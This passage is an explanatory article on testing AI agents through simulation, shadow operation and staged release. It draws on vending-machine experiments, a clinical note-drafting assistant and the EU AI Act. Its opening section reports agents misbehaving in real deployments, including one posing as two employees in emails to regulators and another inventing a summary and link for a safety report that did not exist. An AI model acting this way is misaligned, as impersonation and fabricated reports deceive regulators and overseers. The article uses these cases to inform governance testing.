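| Giving in to customers | Customers could not haggle | Discounts, free goods and almost free credit |
| Impersonation | None | Customers posed as staff; Mona posed as two employees in emails to city regulators |
| Breaking the law by accident | None | The onion contract and the $10 wage |
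| Too few customers | A formula supplied them | The café and the San Francisco shop |

The simulation was good at revealing failures that come from the model's own memory and reasoning, but it missed most of those that required a real person with something to gain, or an institution such as a regulator. The missed failures are the ones a governance layer has to handle, so missing them matters more in a test of governance than in a test of competence. Anthropic similarly writes that simulations like Vending-Bench "only get you so far".

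In the simulations, models mostly lied to make money, whereas practically every lie that Andon Labs found on the office machines was an attempt to please somebody. When one agent had to produce a safety inspection report that didn't exist, it wrote a summary and supplied a made-up link. If this difference is real, tuning a governance layer to catch greed in a simulation would prepare it for the wrong motive in real deployments.

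But the comparison is not controlled. The office machines ran on models from 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4, while most of the documented lies to suppliers come from 2026 models. The customers were also unusual, since many worked at AI companies and at each site they usually tried to trick the agent several times a day. By the second phase of Project Vend, the staff had begun to tire of pressing for discounts, which may explain part of the shop's improvement. Andon Labs also stepped in regularly when things went wrong.

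The real shop was partly simulated. In the first phase, Anthropic had Andon Labs play the wholesaler without making this apparent to the model, and the email tool could not send real emails. Andon Labs also built lessons from its real machines into Vending-Bench 2. Any resemblance between that version and the machines is therefore partly copied, so only results from the original Vending-Bench can count as predictions.

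A fair test would run the same model, tools and rules in a real shop and in a simulation of that shop. The team would finalize its forecast before the shop opened to ordinary customers. No published study appears to have done this for a full year, or to have compared a year-long simulation of a governance layer with a real year of the same system.

A company may switch models during the year, so the insurer can lock a separate forecast for each month. It can then test the forecasts for the first three months before the system changes. Each major update requires a new simulation and a new forecast.

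### From simulation to full use

Between simulation and full use, a company can add stages in which mistakes do less harm. In *shadow operation*, the AI works on real cases but people make all the decisions. The insurer's AI would read each day's 200 claims and record what it would pay, while claims handlers settled them as usual.

Shadow operation replaces invented claims with real ones but, as with replay, customers never react to the AI's decisions. Nobody haggles with it or learns to ask for £950 instead of £1,100. Each disagreement between the AI and the handler also needs investigating, because the handler is sometimes wrong.

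In a *limited release*, the AI decides a small share of real claims. The insurer should choose these claims at random, because if handlers pass on only the ones that look easy, the results will overstate the AI's performance. Random selection also provides a comparison group, since the handlers settle the remaining claims in the same weeks.

Suppose the simulated year predicts wrongful payments in 0.1% of claims. A cautious first year might look like this:

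| Stage | Claims the AI handles | Expected wrongful decisions | 95% upper limit on the rate if there are none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation on all claims, 30 days | 6,000 | 6 | 0.05% |
| 5% of claims, 60 days | 600 | 0.6 | 0.5% |
| 25% of claims, 90 days | 4,500 | 4.5 | 0.07% |
| All claims, 185 days | 37,000 | 37 | 0.008% |

The 5% stage is too small to confirm the forecast, but it can reveal a serious underestimate. If the true rate were five times the forecast, there would be a 95% chance of at least one wrongful payment among the 600. A single wrongful payment proves little, however, because there would be a 45% chance of at least one even if the forecast were right. The stage is more useful for finding common problems missing from the simulation, such as customers who reply to the wrong address.

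Monitoring then has to continue for as long as the AI is in use. With about six wrongful payments expected each month, chance alone produces twelve or more in roughly 2% of months, so twelve would be a reasonable trigger for an investigation. The insurer also has to allow for mistakes that are discovered late. If a plumber's report takes 55 days to reveal one, the 5% stage will be almost over before the first such reports arrive.

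### A governed assistant in real clinics

*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes continued monitoring of Hyperscribe, a deployed system that listens to medical appointments and drafts entries for the patient's record. Hyperscribe can produce only certain types of entry. When audit logging is on, it records each step, so engineers can trace an error to its source.

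Before the company changes the live system, it runs the new version on 823 test cases, 736 from real appointments and 87 invented. Twenty clinicians wrote the scoring criteria, which took 919 hours including training. Clinicians using the live system can comment during or after an appointment, and their comments lead to further changes.

The live comments revealed faults that the test cases could not. Clinicians complained that they couldn't stop a paused recording without resuming it first, a problem that never arises when the software processes a finished transcript. In one case, Hyperscribe attributed a father's psychiatric problems to the patient. After the engineers rewrote the instructions for telling speakers apart and switched speech-recognition software, complaints of this kind fell to two.

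Between September and December 2025, the share of comments reporting errors fell from 78.6% to 30.0%, and the share of positive comments rose from 14.3% to 45.0%. These changes are weaker evidence than they look because there were only 107 comments in total, and the percentages are consistent with as few as 14 in September and 20 in December. Comments are also voluntary, so the share reporting errors is not an error rate.

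The test scores don't clearly support the company's explanation either. Shah and colleagues say complaints about thin treatment plans disappeared partly because of a new data format and a new way of detecting instructions. Yet when the team tested what appear to be the same changes on the 823 cases, the median score stayed at about 84%. It rose to about 95% only after an update to the underlying language models. Either the test cases missed an improvement that users noticed, or the new models caused most of the improvement.

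The study also tested how realistic the invented cases were. Clinicians who didn't know a case's origin identified 86% of the invented ones, but also mistook 37% of the real ones for invented. They mentioned perfect turn-taking and unnaturally polished language as signs that a case was invented.

Four of the nine researchers, including the lead researcher, work for Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe. The researchers give "Cross-patient data contamination (root cause unclear)" as an example of a problem that needed longer investigation. One such fault could matter more than an 11-point rise in the median score.

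### Matching the evidence to the stakes

Engineers who use computer models to design medical devices have a standard for deciding how much checking is enough. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published it in 2018 as V&V 40 ("V&V" stands for verification and validation). The engineer first states the question the model should help answer and how the answer will be used. The engineer then assesses *model risk*, which combines how much the decision depends on the model with how much harm a wrong decision could do. The higher the model risk, the more evidence the engineer needs.

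That evidence covers whether the code is correct, how closely the model's output matches real measurements, and how similar the conditions of those measurements are to the intended use. The standard sets no universal pass mark, and its authors had models of physical devices in mind, not AI agents. The reasoning carries over well, though. For the insurer, it might look like this:

| Decision | Reliance on the simulation | Harm if it is wrong | Reasonable evidence |
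|---|---|---|---|
| Which rules to try in shadow operation | High | Very low | Several paired runs |
| Whether to start with 5% of claims | Moderate, alongside shadow results | Limited and mostly reversible | A locked forecast that held in shadow operation |
| Whether to raise the automatic limit to £10,000 | Low, if there are real results at £1,000 | High | Months of audited real claims and a gradual increase |
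| Whether to remove human approval because the simulated year went well | Total | High | A close match with real deployments under varied conditions, which nobody has yet |

The same simulated year can therefore provide enough evidence for the first decision in a staged release but far too little for the last. Staging the release reduces both the reliance on the simulation and the harm from a mistake.

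The European Union's AI Act also ties its demands to risk, and its strictest duties for permitted systems apply to a list of "high-risk" uses. The list probably doesn't cover an AI that settles home insurance claims, since the entry for insurance is about risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. It probably does cover an AI that recruits or dismisses workers, so these duties are more likely to apply to the Stockholm café than to the insurer.

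The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to test them before release against measures and thresholds fixed in advance, much like a locked forecast. It also allows tests in real-world conditions, which it distinguishes from tests in a laboratory or simulation. For most listed uses, the developer needs a plan approved by the national authority, participants' informed consent, and a way to reverse or disregard the AI's decisions. Such a test may last six months, and the developer can extend it by another six, so the longest test permitted is one year.

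After release, the developer must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, under a written monitoring plan. It must report serious incidents within 15 days, and sooner in the most serious cases. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements until, at the latest, 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A company planning a deployment should check the amended text for the date that applies.

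The Act requires companies that use high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. A company that wants to compare a simulated year with a real one will have to keep them longer.
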